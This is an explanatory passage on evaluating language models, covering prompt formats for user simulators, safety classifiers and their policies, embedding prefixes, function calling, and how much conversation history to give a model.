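Eleven cases are enough to show that the change of prompt hurt the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B. Eight answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way. If the prompts had been equally good, the chance of a split that uneven would have been 1 in 128. But 11 cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% interval for eight out of 11 runs from about 43% to 90%, and for zero out of 11 from 0% to 26%. Khedar and colleagues call this model the most sensitive of the three, but they base that on very few cases. The experiment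 also used only one generic prompt, and a version that listed the five labels might have done much better.

### Writing the next user turn

Definitions are harder to write when the task has no list of answers. A model that imitates a chatbot's users has to reproduce how people phrase requests, how much they reveal at once and when they end the conversation. UserLM-8b learned this from real conversations, but Naous and colleagues had to describe it in the instructions for the chat models they compared it with, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small Llama models.

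The prompt for general-purpose models built on prompts from earlier research and added advice about how people write. It gave the model a goal and explained that users make typos, use imperfect punctuation and tend to be lazy because typing takes effort. It also included instructions to spread information over several turns and not to overdo any of these behaviors. The models had to produce an end-of-conversation marker once they judged that the goal had been met.

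Naous and colleagues tried several variants and kept the one with the lowest perplexity on WildChat conversations set aside for this purpose. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

> perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens)

where each probability takes account of the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

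With the person's goal in the prompt, UserLM-8b reached a perplexity of 4.3 on held-out WildChat messages. The two chat models in this test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reached 16.1 and 21.4. UserLM-8b had an advantage because it was trained on other WildChat conversations, but it also led on PRISM, a separate collection, with 7.4 against 20.8 and 36.3.

The researchers then measured the behaviour of the two GPT models, UserLM-8b and, where possible, real people. The next table gives the results as percentages. For the second measure, lower is better.

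| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4 | 66.1 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the stated goal | 7.7 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation where the person did (F1) | 1.4 | 15.3 | 63.5 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 80.2 | 94.0 | – |
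| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests another topic | 71.0 | 88.7 | 94.7 | – |

F1 combines the share of a model's endings that were correct with the share of real endings it found. GPT-4o mini was usually right when it ended a conversation, but it rarely did so. Another fine-tuned model, USP-8b, scored slightly higher than UserLM-8b on the last two measures.

### Did the chat models have a fair chance?

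Naous and colleagues put more effort into prompting than many studies do. They compared several prompts, chose between them using separate data, and covered the role, the style and the stopping rule. A hastily written prompt is therefore not a good explanation for the whole gap.

But the prompt chosen by perplexity may not have been the best for every measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real users' messages, whereas most of the behaviour tests scored messages the models wrote themselves. The paper reports no perplexity results for GPT-4o, so the researchers may have chosen its prompt using other models.

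Two of the tests also scored behavior that the instructions didn't fully explain. In one, the chat models were told to stop when they thought the goal had been met, but they scored higher for stopping where the real person had stopped. People also leave because they are bored, busy or annoyed, and UserLM-8b could learn these habits from its data.

In the test of staying in the role, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant asked the user for the answer. A simulator failed if it tried to answer. The published prompt for starting a conversation tells the model to act like a human user, but it doesn't say that the user doesn't know the answer. That omission may partly explain GPT-4o's result of 39%. Repeating the test with a sentence about this added to the prompt would show how much the omission affected the result.

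*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* applied the same prompting strategy to newer models. Qwen3.5-9B explicitly ended 91% of its conversations, Kimi-K2.6 64% and GPT-5.6-Sol 50%, compared with 38% for UserLM-8b. The earlier finding that prompted chat models rarely end conversations therefore no longer holds for all of them, although this measure doesn't show whether the conversations ended at the right moment.

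The newer chat models also conveyed more of the goal than UserLM-8b, but they still sounded less like people. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of them, passed the naturalness test in 36% of conversations when the goal had one part and in 3% when it had seven, compared with 76% and 29% for UserLM-8b. Real users gave 56% of their goal in the first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 70–77%, even though the prompting strategy calls for giving information gradually. This kind of instruction apparently helps models stay on task more than it helps them sound natural.

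How Naous and colleagues ran UserLM-8b matters as well. For the results in the table above, they used the model without any filters. They then had it hold whole conversations with GPT-4o about mathematics and programming tasks, and its unfiltered messages weren't good enough. They added four restrictions:

- It could not begin a message with "I", "You" or "Here".
- It could not end the conversation.
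- The software discarded any message of more than 25 words or fewer than three, and generated a new one.
- The software also discarded exact repetitions of the goal or of an earlier message.

The two GPT models that played the user in the same experiment had no such restrictions. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of the tasks when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic conversations. The 25-word limit may also have contributed, because they introduced it to stop UserLM-8b from revealing the whole problem at once.

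Missing information is another likely cause. On the mathematics tasks, UserLM-8b conveyed 77% of the necessary details and the assistant solved 46% of the problems. With GPT-4o as the user, 97% of the details were conveyed and the assistant solved 85%. On the programming tasks, the two simulators conveyed similar shares of the details, 77% and 79%, and the assistant's scores were also much closer, at 63% and 70%. An assistant can't reliably solve a problem when the user leaves out part of it, so some of the 17-point drop probably reflects incomplete questions rather than a weakness of the assistant.

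### An open user header with no instruction

Shekkizhar and colleagues did the opposite. They gave the model an open user header and no instruction, because they wanted to find out whether its default continuation shows any awareness of how a person might react.

A message counted as a genuine follow-up if it referred to, reacted to or built on something specific in the conversation. GPT-5.4 mini made the judgements and agreed with human reviewers in 90.5% of the cases they checked. The definition is broad enough that it can include messages a person wouldn't write. For example, one text from gpt-oss-120b counted as genuine although it began with a marker for the model's internal reasoning and then continued the assistant's chemistry problem.

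Raising the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3.5-27B's rate of good follow-ups from 0% to 22% on GSM8K and from 1.5% to 35.9% on GPQA Diamond. The model had answered 95.8% of the GSM8K problems correctly at temperature 0, so a high score on a task doesn't imply good follow-ups. Larger models weren't consistently better. At temperature 1 on GSM8K, the smallest Qwen3.5 model reached 13.7%, while one with 122 billion parameters reached only 3.3%.

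GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so the rise there is far too large to be chance. Temperature also matters for comparisons with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues ran its simulated conversations at temperature 1, and *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) lists 1 as their recommended setting. Comparing UserLM-8b with a chat model at temperature 0 would therefore put the chat model at a disadvantage, separate from any effect of its instructions.

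The rates also depended on the conversation. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, GLM-4.7's rate on GSM8K rose from 1% to 55% and gpt-oss-120b's from 0% to 24%, because an incomplete answer gives a user something obvious to ask for. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 0%. The low rates are partly due to the choice of questions, since GSM8K answers normally leave little to discuss.

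Naous and colleagues gave chat models a written instruction to act as the user, while Shekkizhar and colleagues gave them an open user header. Neither study combined the two. An evaluator could test a chat model with the instruction alone, the header alone and both together, using the same conversations and temperature. If the combination worked best, then the UserLM study would have underestimated what the chat models could do, even with its carefully chosen prompts.

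## Running specialised models in their own format

An evaluator has to describe the task in words for a general-purpose chat model, but a task-specialised model already has a prompt format that the evaluator mostly has to reproduce. It is easy to get this format wrong because the software usually assembles the final prompt without showing it.

### Reproducing a documented format

The first place to look for a model's format is its model card, where the developer describes the model. Some cards give the full format, but others give only a few lines of sample code. If the card is unclear, the evaluator can check the chat template among the model's files or the appendix of the paper that introduced the model. Sample code needs careful reading because its author may have had a different use in mind, as with UserLM-8b.

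The next step is to format one example and print the complete string before the software splits it into tokens. Comparing this string with the model card, character by character, can reveal errors that aren't visible in a score. The open header may be missing, or the start-of-text marker may appear twice because two parts of the software each added one. Some templates also insert text the evaluator didn't write, such as a default system message. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator can't see the final string and has to check the request against the documentation instead.

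A string that looks right can still give poor results, so the evaluator should also try to reproduce a published score, using the same data and the same metric. Chance determines how close the result should be. If a model gets a share p of n examples right, the standard error of that share is

> standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a published accuracy of 80% and 500 examples, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. A result between about 76.5% and 83.5% would be compatible with a correct setup, but 65% would not.

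Reproduction can fail even with well-known models and released code. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, researchers re-ran a 2026 study by Li, Li and Zhou that had tested four models on mathematics problems. Using the original prompt without a chat template, they matched the published scores for LLaMA-3.2-3B, but matched them at only some difficulty levels for two other models and at none for Qwen2.5-3B. The released code applied a chat template to the three Qwen models, but using it produced scores below the published ones at every level. The researchers had to reconstruct the set of test questions, which may explain part of the mismatch.

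The badly formatted baseline also made the new method look more useful than it was. Li and colleagues had reported that a small added network, which chooses which of a model's layers to skip or repeat, raised accuracy. In the re-run with their prompt, the network helped only where the ordinary model's answers were in the wrong format, and it did so by repairing the format. With a prompt that already fixed the format, the network's first choice was always to run the model normally.

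A score that matches the developer's published one confirms the setup only for the task tested. It doesn't show that the setup is the best one, since the developer may have used a mediocre prompt.

Finally, the evaluator needs a rule that maps each output to one of the benchmark's labels and covers outputs that match no label, like those that reduced the score of Augur's fine-tuned model to 0% under a generic prompt. Reading some raw outputs helps catch text that a parser wrongly counts as an answer. For example, Li and colleagues' prompt asked for the answer in a box, with the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder, and Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder in 44% of its outputs. The evaluator should settle the rule before seeing any test scores, to avoid the temptation to choose the mapping that gives the expected result.

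### Safety classifiers and their built-in policies

A safety classifier reads some text and decides whether it breaks a set of rules, called a policy. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 4, a classifier with 12 billion parameters, on its own policy to check what people write to chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Unless the evaluator overrides this policy, the model applies it to every text, even if the benchmark has different rules. The evaluator can easily notice this by printing the full prompt, as described above.

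*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) explains how to override the policy in vLLM, a program for running open-weight models. The evaluator passes a list of category names and definitions as an extra argument to the chat template, which uses them in place of Meta's categories. The rest of the native format stays the same.

The team tested Llama Guard 4 with both policies on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, in four groups of 1,000: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that resembled those, and posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets. Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They found nothing harmful in the posts from organisations, so any flag in that group was a false alarm.

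The team also tested Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model that they treat as Llama Guard 4's base, and a second pair of models from Mistral. The scores below are F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged posts that were harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful posts that the model flagged):

> F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

| Model and policy | F1, random posts | F1, posts Bluesky had labelled | F1, similar posts | Flagged posts from organisations |
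|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own policy | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 7.3% |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.6% |

The Llama Guard row with the model's own policy shows how well Meta's rules fit Bluesky. The fit can't be perfect, because Bluesky labels things like rude remarks and non-sexual nudity, which matter less in a policy for chatbots. This score is the relevant one for someone who plans to use the classifier unchanged. The row with Bluesky's policy shows how well the model applies rules given in the prompt. It is the fairer comparison with Llama 4 Scout, which also received Bluesky's rules.

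Most of the improvement on random posts came from fewer false alarms. Only 2.7% of these posts were harmful, so the rise in recall from 42% to 50% amounts to about two posts. The share of posts that the model flagged fell from 11.5% to 7.5%, and precision rose from 9% to 16%. On posts from organisations, false alarms fell from 15.3% to 4.5%. This drop is based on many more posts and is the clearest evidence that the new policy changed the model's behaviour.

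Even with Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4 still did worse than Llama 4 Scout on all four groups, and Majumdar and colleagues conclude that classifiers with a fixed policy are difficult to steer. But Scout is a much larger model, and size alone could account for some of the gap. The classifier was also judging unfamiliar material, since Meta trained it on chatbot conversations and not on public posts with images. And the team tried only one version of the replacement policy, which contained the label definitions and detailed rules but not Bluesky's community guidelines. The replacement policy helped, but the results don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the fine-tuning.

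Testing Llama 4 Scout with Llama Guard's policy would have helped to explain the gap, but the team didn't run this crossover test. If Scout had also done badly, most of Llama Guard's low score under its own policy would be due to the policy itself.

Shieldstral's developers fine-tuned it to accept a different policy in each prompt, so it needs no override. The 3-billion-parameter model expects three fields: an instruction, a query and a document. Majumdar and colleagues put the policy in the instruction, a question about one label in the query and the post in the document. They asked about each of the ten harm labels separately. They counted the post as safe if every label scored below the default threshold of 0.5, and otherwise took the label with the highest score.

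This mapping may have contributed to the model's poor result on random posts, where it found 96% of the harmful ones but flagged 34% of all posts. A harmless post has to pass ten separate checks. If each check wrongly flagged 4% of harmless posts, and the errors were independent, the share of harmless posts flagged at least once would be

> 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

The real errors are probably not independent, but the calculation shows how a low error rate on each question can add up to a high overall error rate. The Mistral chat model, which made a single choice among all the labels, flagged 9.7% of random posts. A higher threshold for Shieldstral, chosen on a development set, would be easy to try before concluding that the model flags too much.

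A safety classifier's score can depend more on the benchmark's policy than on the choice of classifier. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 classifiers on more than 100,000 examples based on published rules from eight fields. Llama Guard 4's F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 83.5 on cybersecurity and between 62 and 66 on social media, but 5.3 on examples based on the EU AI Act. The older Llama Guard 2 scored 47.8 on the AI Act examples. A score as low as 5.3 can mean that the classifier's categories don't include the rule, or that the model fails to recognise violations. An evaluator can find out which by checking whether the policy in the printed prompt covers the rule.

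### Embedding models and their prefixes

Search software ranks documents by how close their embeddings, or vectors, are to the embedding of the query. A common measure is cosine similarity,

> similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q is the query's vector and d the document's. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

A question may share few words with the passage that answers it, yet can be nearly identical to another question about the same subject. A search model has to place the question close to its answer, not to other questions. Some developers therefore add a prefix to each text in training to mark its role, such as "query:" and "passage:" for the E5 models. The same sentence then gets a different vector depending on its prefix. If an evaluator leaves the prefixes out or uses "query:" for everything, the model still returns vectors and the software still ranks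 the documents, so the only sign of the error is a lower score.

Software usually computes the document vectors once and stores them. Changing the query prefix therefore takes little compute, but changing the document prefix means processing the whole collection again. Before doing that, the evaluator can embed one sentence with and without the prefix. If the two vectors are identical, the software is discarding the prefix. The evaluator can also print the string the model receives to check whether the software is adding a prefix that the evaluator has already typed.

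Newer embedding models often accept a full instruction instead of a fixed prefix, so evaluators have to choose one. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that the single prompt used for a leaderboard score can put a model well below or above its typical result. One possible reason, judging from their lists of best and worst prompts, is that the prompt doesn't fit the task. For the BGE models, the leaderboard used the same default on all 11 tasks: "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:". This describes a search query, but several of the tasks didn't involve search. The table shows the scores of BGE-base, the middle of three sizes, on five of the tasks.

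| Task | Default prompt | Best prompt | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments on a controversial question | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.035 |
| Finding evidence for a factual claim | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.500 |
| Rating the similarity of sentences (2015 data) | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.700 |
| Rating the similarity of news articles (2022 data) | 0.466 | 0.678 | 0.466 |
| Classifying the sentiment of tweets | 0.417 | 0.518 | 0.417 |

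The default was the best prompt on both search tasks, where the alternatives could score far lower. The prompt that lowered the score to 0.035 was a reasonable phrase that named the task and the dataset. On tweets, however, the default was the worst prompt, ten points behind the plain instruction "Label this example:". Results on the two similarity tasks went in opposite directions, so a mismatch between the prompt and the task can't be the whole explanation.

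For a search task, the documented prompt is a good choice, and evaluators should be slow to replace it. For other uses of the same model, they could try a few alternatives on a development set. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen estimate that trying a handful of prompts can raise scores by up to ten points with almost no effort. They also recommend that leaderboards report results over several prompts. Their six models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to the prompt. The median variation across prompts was 2–6% of the average score, but for the BGE models the variation reached 30–45% on individual tasks.

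### Function calling

In function calling, a model uses other software by naming a function and supplying its inputs. In the train example, the assistant might have a function called change_booking that takes a booking number and a new date. To change the booking, the model has to choose this function and fill in both values correctly.

An evaluator can present the function to the model in two ways. With a native tool interface, the evaluator passes the function's name, description and inputs as structured data. The model's template or the developer's server converts them into the layout the model was trained on, and the call also comes back as structured data. With a text prompt, the evaluator pastes the description into an ordinary message, explains how to write a call and extracts the call from the reply with a parser. A model that wasn't trained to call functions can only be tested with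 a text prompt.

Whether a model calls functions through its native interface or a text prompt affects what its score measures. With a text prompt, a model can pick the right function and values but lose the point because it put a sentence before the call or used the wrong brackets. A native interface avoids most of these errors, provided the developer's conversion works. If one model uses its native interface and another uses a text prompt, the gap between their scores partly reflects that difference. Running the same model both ways, with the same functions and requests, shows how much the interface affects its score.

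*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this ability. It covers single calls, several calls at once and longer tasks in which earlier steps affect later ones, in various programming languages. It also tests whether a model avoids making a call when none is appropriate. To score a call, the benchmark converts it into a syntax tree, a structure that separates the function's name from its inputs. The benchmark can then check each part without running any code, which lets the test grow to thousands of functions. Scoring also depends less on layout, since extra spaces don't change the tree. But a call that can't be parsed has no tree, and a text prompt makes such calls more likely.

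The fourth version of the benchmark supports models with and without native function calling, according to *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for EvalScope, a separate harness that can run it. This version tests web search, memory and format sensitivity as building blocks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Treating format sensitivity as a separate result makes sense for developers whose products have to use text prompts, but it matters less for those who will use the native interface, which fixes most of the layout.

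Evaluators reading a function-calling leaderboard should therefore check which interface each entry used. If a model is listed under two interfaces, the entry that matches the planned product is the relevant one. For a question about ability, the higher score is better evidence, as long as rival models were also tested with both interfaces.

### When the native format does worse

Models often do best in the format they were trained on, and the advice so far is based on this. But two recent studies found cases where a plainer format did better. Both studies tested general-purpose chat models, whose native format is their chat template.

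In *CaLLM*, Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026) developed a way to train a model on a series of tasks without it losing earlier skills. Their baseline was the model before this training, a compressed version of Gemma 3 12B. They formatted all their data in the style of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, as plain text with one heading for the instruction and another for the response. To check that this format wasn't unfair to the baseline, they ran the baseline again with Gemma's own chat template and kept all other settings the same.

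On TRACE-8, a set of eight varied tasks, the baseline averaged 0.31 with the Alpaca layout and 0.21 with the native template. The native template didn't score higher on any task, and the gap was largest on those that need a short or strictly formatted answer, such as completing code, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. This may be because the chat template encourages conversational replies, which surround the answer with explanation that the scoring program isn't designed to handle. Celik and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

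On CITB-19, a set of 19 dialogue tasks, the two formats had similar average scores, 0.34 and 0.35. But with the native template, scores fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 1 on some tasks that involve writing text, and rose by about as much on tasks that involve choosing an answer. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed these changes.

Celik and colleagues kept the Alpaca layout for the baseline because it made the baseline stronger against their own method. That is a sensible rule for testing a new method against an existing model, but the better of two formats can still be poor. Even with the Alpaca layout, Gemma correctly answered only 5% of one set of arithmetic problems and 7% of the other. One training method raised these figures to 67% and 54%. Some of that gain may be new skill, and some may just come from the model learning to write its answer in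 the form required for scoring.

The mathematics study shows more clearly where such a loss can come from. Its researchers gave each model the same text with and without the chat template, and also compared six prompts, two without the template and four with it. The following table shows the percentages of correct answers. The first two columns of scores come from 200 questions and the last two from 10,000.

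| Model | Same text, no template | Same text, template | Best prompt without template | Best prompt with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.4 | 19.3 |

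When the prompt text is the same with and without the template, the template seems to lower scores, severely for Qwen3-32B. But when each format gets a prompt that suits it, the gap shrinks to less than four points for five of the models, and Qwen3-32B scores far higher with the template than without it. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts with the template also had different wording and a different scoring program. There were also more of them, which gave the template more chances to do well.

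Some of the successful template prompts began the model's answer for it, so that it only had to fill in the box. Others presented a worked example as an earlier exchange, with the question in a user message and the answer in an assistant message. The version that scored 1.0% put the example and the new question in a single user message. The template may therefore have done badly mainly because the rest of the prompt wasn't written for it.

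The length limit also affected the results. The researchers followed the original study and stopped every answer after 50 tokens, so a model that began by explaining its reasoning often reached the limit before giving its boxed answer. Without the template, Qwen3-32B solved 16.6% of the problems at the second-hardest of five levels under this limit, and 70.6% when allowed 1,024 tokens. This increase was larger than the one from the best template prompt, although the length limit is not part of the format. Under a tight limit, the format that scores best is the one that makes the model answer at once, which may not be the best format for solving problems.

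Neither study is evidence that a narrowly specialised model would do better outside its own format, because both tested chat models, which are trained on a much wider range of layouts.

### When to test a second format

Evaluators should run every model in its documented format first, and often that is enough. A second format is worth testing when they can't reproduce a published score, or when many outputs are unreadable or stop before the answer. If the outputs are the problem, evaluators should raise the length limit before changing anything else.

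Another reason is a mismatch between the task and the developer's purpose, as when the default prompt for classifying tweets is one written for search. A specialised model that scores below its own base model is also worth rechecking. Llama Guard 4 scored below its base model on Bluesky's posts, and replacing its policy recovered part of the difference. Finally, a change of format could easily reverse a decision that depends on a gap of a few points.

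The second format should differ from the first in only one respect, such as the template, the policy or the position of a worked example. The test can be small if the aim is only to catch a serious failure. On 200 questions, Qwen3-32B gave 78 fewer correct answers with the chat template, a drop large enough to be obvious. Qwen3-8B gave one fewer, which could be chance. When the results are that close, the documented format is the better choice because other people can reproduce it.

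## Keeping, trimming or flattening the conversation

When a test has several turns, the evaluator must also decide how much of the earlier conversation to give each model, and in what form. A specialised model's documentation often specifies this. For example, UserLM-8b should be given every earlier message in its original role. General-purpose chat models accept many arrangements, and the choice of arrangement can change a score by 20 points or more.

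### The options

Let u₁, u₂ and so on stand for the user's messages, and r₁, r₂ and so on for the assistant's replies. At turn t, the model reads the user's message uₜ and writes the reply rₜ. The options differ in what else the model reads.

| Option | What the model reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | u₁, r₁, …, uₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, uₜ | Nothing |
| User turns only | u₁, u₂, …, uₜ | Everything the assistant said |
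| Last exchange only | uₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, uₜ | Everything before that exchange, often including the original request |
| Summary | u₁, s₁, …, uₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, uₜ, where s is a short summary of each reply | Any detail that the summaries leave out |
| No history | uₜ | The whole earlier conversation |
| Flattened transcript | One message that contains the text of u₁, r₁, …, uₜ | No words, but the special tokens that mark who wrote each message |

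Suppose the passenger in the train example asks about Sunday, the assistant lists two trains, and the passenger writes "the second one pls". If only the user turns are kept, the model can't tell which train that is. If only the last exchange is kept, the model sees the list but may not see any mention of Leeds. A summary works if it names the trains in order, but not if it says only that the assistant gave some options. With no history, the message makes no sense. The flattened transcript contains all the information, but the model has to work out from ordinary text who wrote what.

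If the model plays the user instead, its own earlier messages are the u's and the assistant's are the r's. The trimming research below tested models as assistants, so its results may not apply to user simulators.

Trimming changes the prompt's content, and flattening changes its format. An evaluator can separate the two effects by flattening the full history first and then shortening it.

It is hard to change only the content of a conversation. Removing the assistant's replies leaves several user messages in a row, which is an unusual format for a chat model. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by replacing each reply with a short placeholder. It also added a system message that explained the placeholders and told the model to focus only on the latest message, so its "user turns only" version changed the instructions as well as the content.

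### Problems revealed one piece at a time

The clearest evidence that dialogue history can lower performance comes from Lost in Conversation, a set of tasks by Laban and colleagues. Each task splits a problem that normally fits in one prompt into pieces, which the user reveals one per turn. For example, a user might ask how much a shop earned in a week, then give the price of an item, and then say how many it sold each day. According to Huang and colleagues, all 15 models in the original study did substantially worse this way than when they saw the whole problem at once. Laban and colleagues attributed this mainly to models guessing the missing facts and answering too early.

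Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the models' own replies cause part of the loss. Every model worked through 48 of the set's 103 mathematics problems, each given in four to nine pieces. It did each problem twice, once with the full history and once with only the user's turns. The user's messages were the same both times, and the score was the share of problems the model solved after the last piece.

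| Model | Full history | User turns only | Solved only with full history | Solved only with user turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 | 1 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.063 | 0.354 | 2 | 16 |

The improvement was statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout improved too, but its 10-point rise on 48 problems could be due to chance. The choice of history also affected the gap between models, as Llama-4 Scout solved eight more problems than GPT-4o-mini with the full history but only three more with just the user turns.

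Mistral-7B's result may reflect the setup more than the model's mathematical ability. Each reply had to end with either a final answer or a statement that the model needed more information. When the history included its own replies, Mistral-7B tended to keep producing that statement even after receiving the last piece of information, whereas it gave an answer when they were left out. By then the history could contain several such statements, and the model may have continued the pattern. A setup without this requirement might show a smaller loss.

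Removing the replies also makes the prompt shorter and moves the user's messages closer together. Şenol therefore treats the difference as the net effect of keeping the replies and doesn't attribute all of it to their content.

Huang and colleagues ran all 103 mathematics problems with other models and found an effect in the same direction. Removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. Among the problems that a model solved only without its replies, they found cases where the model had invented a detail early on and kept using it. In another case, a reasoning mistake persisted over several turns until the model concluded that the problem was impossible.

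Keeping only the user's turns works unusually well for these tasks, because the user states every fact needed for the answer. The assistant's replies can add only reasoning, and reasoning about an incomplete problem is often wrong. The same option works poorly for the passenger's "the second one pls", because only the assistant's reply identifies the second one.

### A hundred turns

Şenol's second experiment used much longer conversations, of 100 turns each. In each turn, a user reports events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asks a question that depends on everything reported so far. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each worked through 30 conversations under two conditions. The model received either the full history or only the latest message and an exact summary of the current state, such as the stock in each warehouse.

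With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% over the first five turns to 8–11% from turn 21 onwards. With the summary, it was 65–71% over those later turns. Harder questions don't explain the drop, because in conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was still 10–14% with the full history, compared with 82–86% with the summary.

This is a strong argument for products to keep such records outside the conversation. It is less useful to an evaluator testing whether a model can keep track of changes itself, because the summary does the tracking for it. The summary was also always correct because a separate program calculated it, and Şenol expects summaries written by the model to help less.

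The experiment doesn't show how much of the collapse came from the model's own replies, because the summary shortened the prompt, removed the replies and supplied the correct state all at once. Şenol didn't test a prompt that kept only the user turns. The models were also relatively weak. Gemma 4 31B scored above the target range even on the hardest questions, so stronger models would need a harder test and may behave differently.

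An evaluator reading the outputs could easily miss a failure like this, because a model can reason consistently from the wrong stock level. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated answers to the same prompt became more alike, and the steps within each answer contradicted each other only slightly more often.

### Ordinary conversations

Most chatbot conversations are less artificial than these tests. Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, another collection of chats with AI models. Each had five to ten exchanges about subjects such as programming, science or creative writing. Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.2 each wrote new replies from the second turn onwards.

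The researchers compared the full history with four shorter versions. In the summary version, the tested model had reduced each earlier reply to one sentence. GPT-5 judged which of two replies was better and which stayed more on topic. A researcher checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with 74 on quality. The table shows how many of the four models performed comparably with each shorter version and with the full history.

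| Version | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User turns only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| No history | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous standard here. It covers versions that did better, versions with no significant difference, and versions that did significantly worse, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was no more than 10 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable in a product, because the summaries and the last exchange needed only about an eighth of the text, which saves most of the cost of long prompts. But an evaluator comparing two models a few points apart can't ignore a loss of that size.

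The type of message explains much of the pattern. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that a model could answer without any history. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on an earlier reply, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and 33.1% referred back without giving specific feedback. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did better on follow-ups when they could see the assistant's earlier replies, but did about equally well on new requests with or without them.

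A full history can also distract a model in ordinary conversations. In one, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". When the history included its earlier code, the model carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply, it wrote correct code.

Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, they found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or about 14%. They then took the 96 cases of the three most common types and replaced the assistant's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The pollution disappeared in all 96 cases, which they take as evidence that it was caused by the content of the earlier replies rather than the length of the prompt.

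The test is less decisive than it sounds because the unrelated text contained no mistaken fact or line of code from the conversation for the model to carry over. Some of the cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had regenerated the reply with the original history. A stronger test would include this regeneration as a control and measure whether the unrelated text made the replies worse in other ways.

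### Whose replies are in the history

In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the original conversations and were written by other models. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with each tested model's own replies. Keeping only the user turns now gave better replies than keeping the full history for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b, but the full history still gave better replies for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2.

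A likely reason for the change is that the original replies were often better than what a small model would have written. They came from GPT-4 models and from the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Having them in the conversation helps an 8-billion-parameter model, whose own replies would contain more mistakes for it to repeat.

What the judge sees also matters. When it saw only the final answers and not the models' reasoning, it slightly preferred the replies DeepSeek wrote with the full history. In another version of the main experiment, the judge read only the user's side of the conversation, and keeping only the user turns often did about as well as keeping the full history. An evaluator who trims the history for the models therefore has to decide separately how much of it to show the judge.

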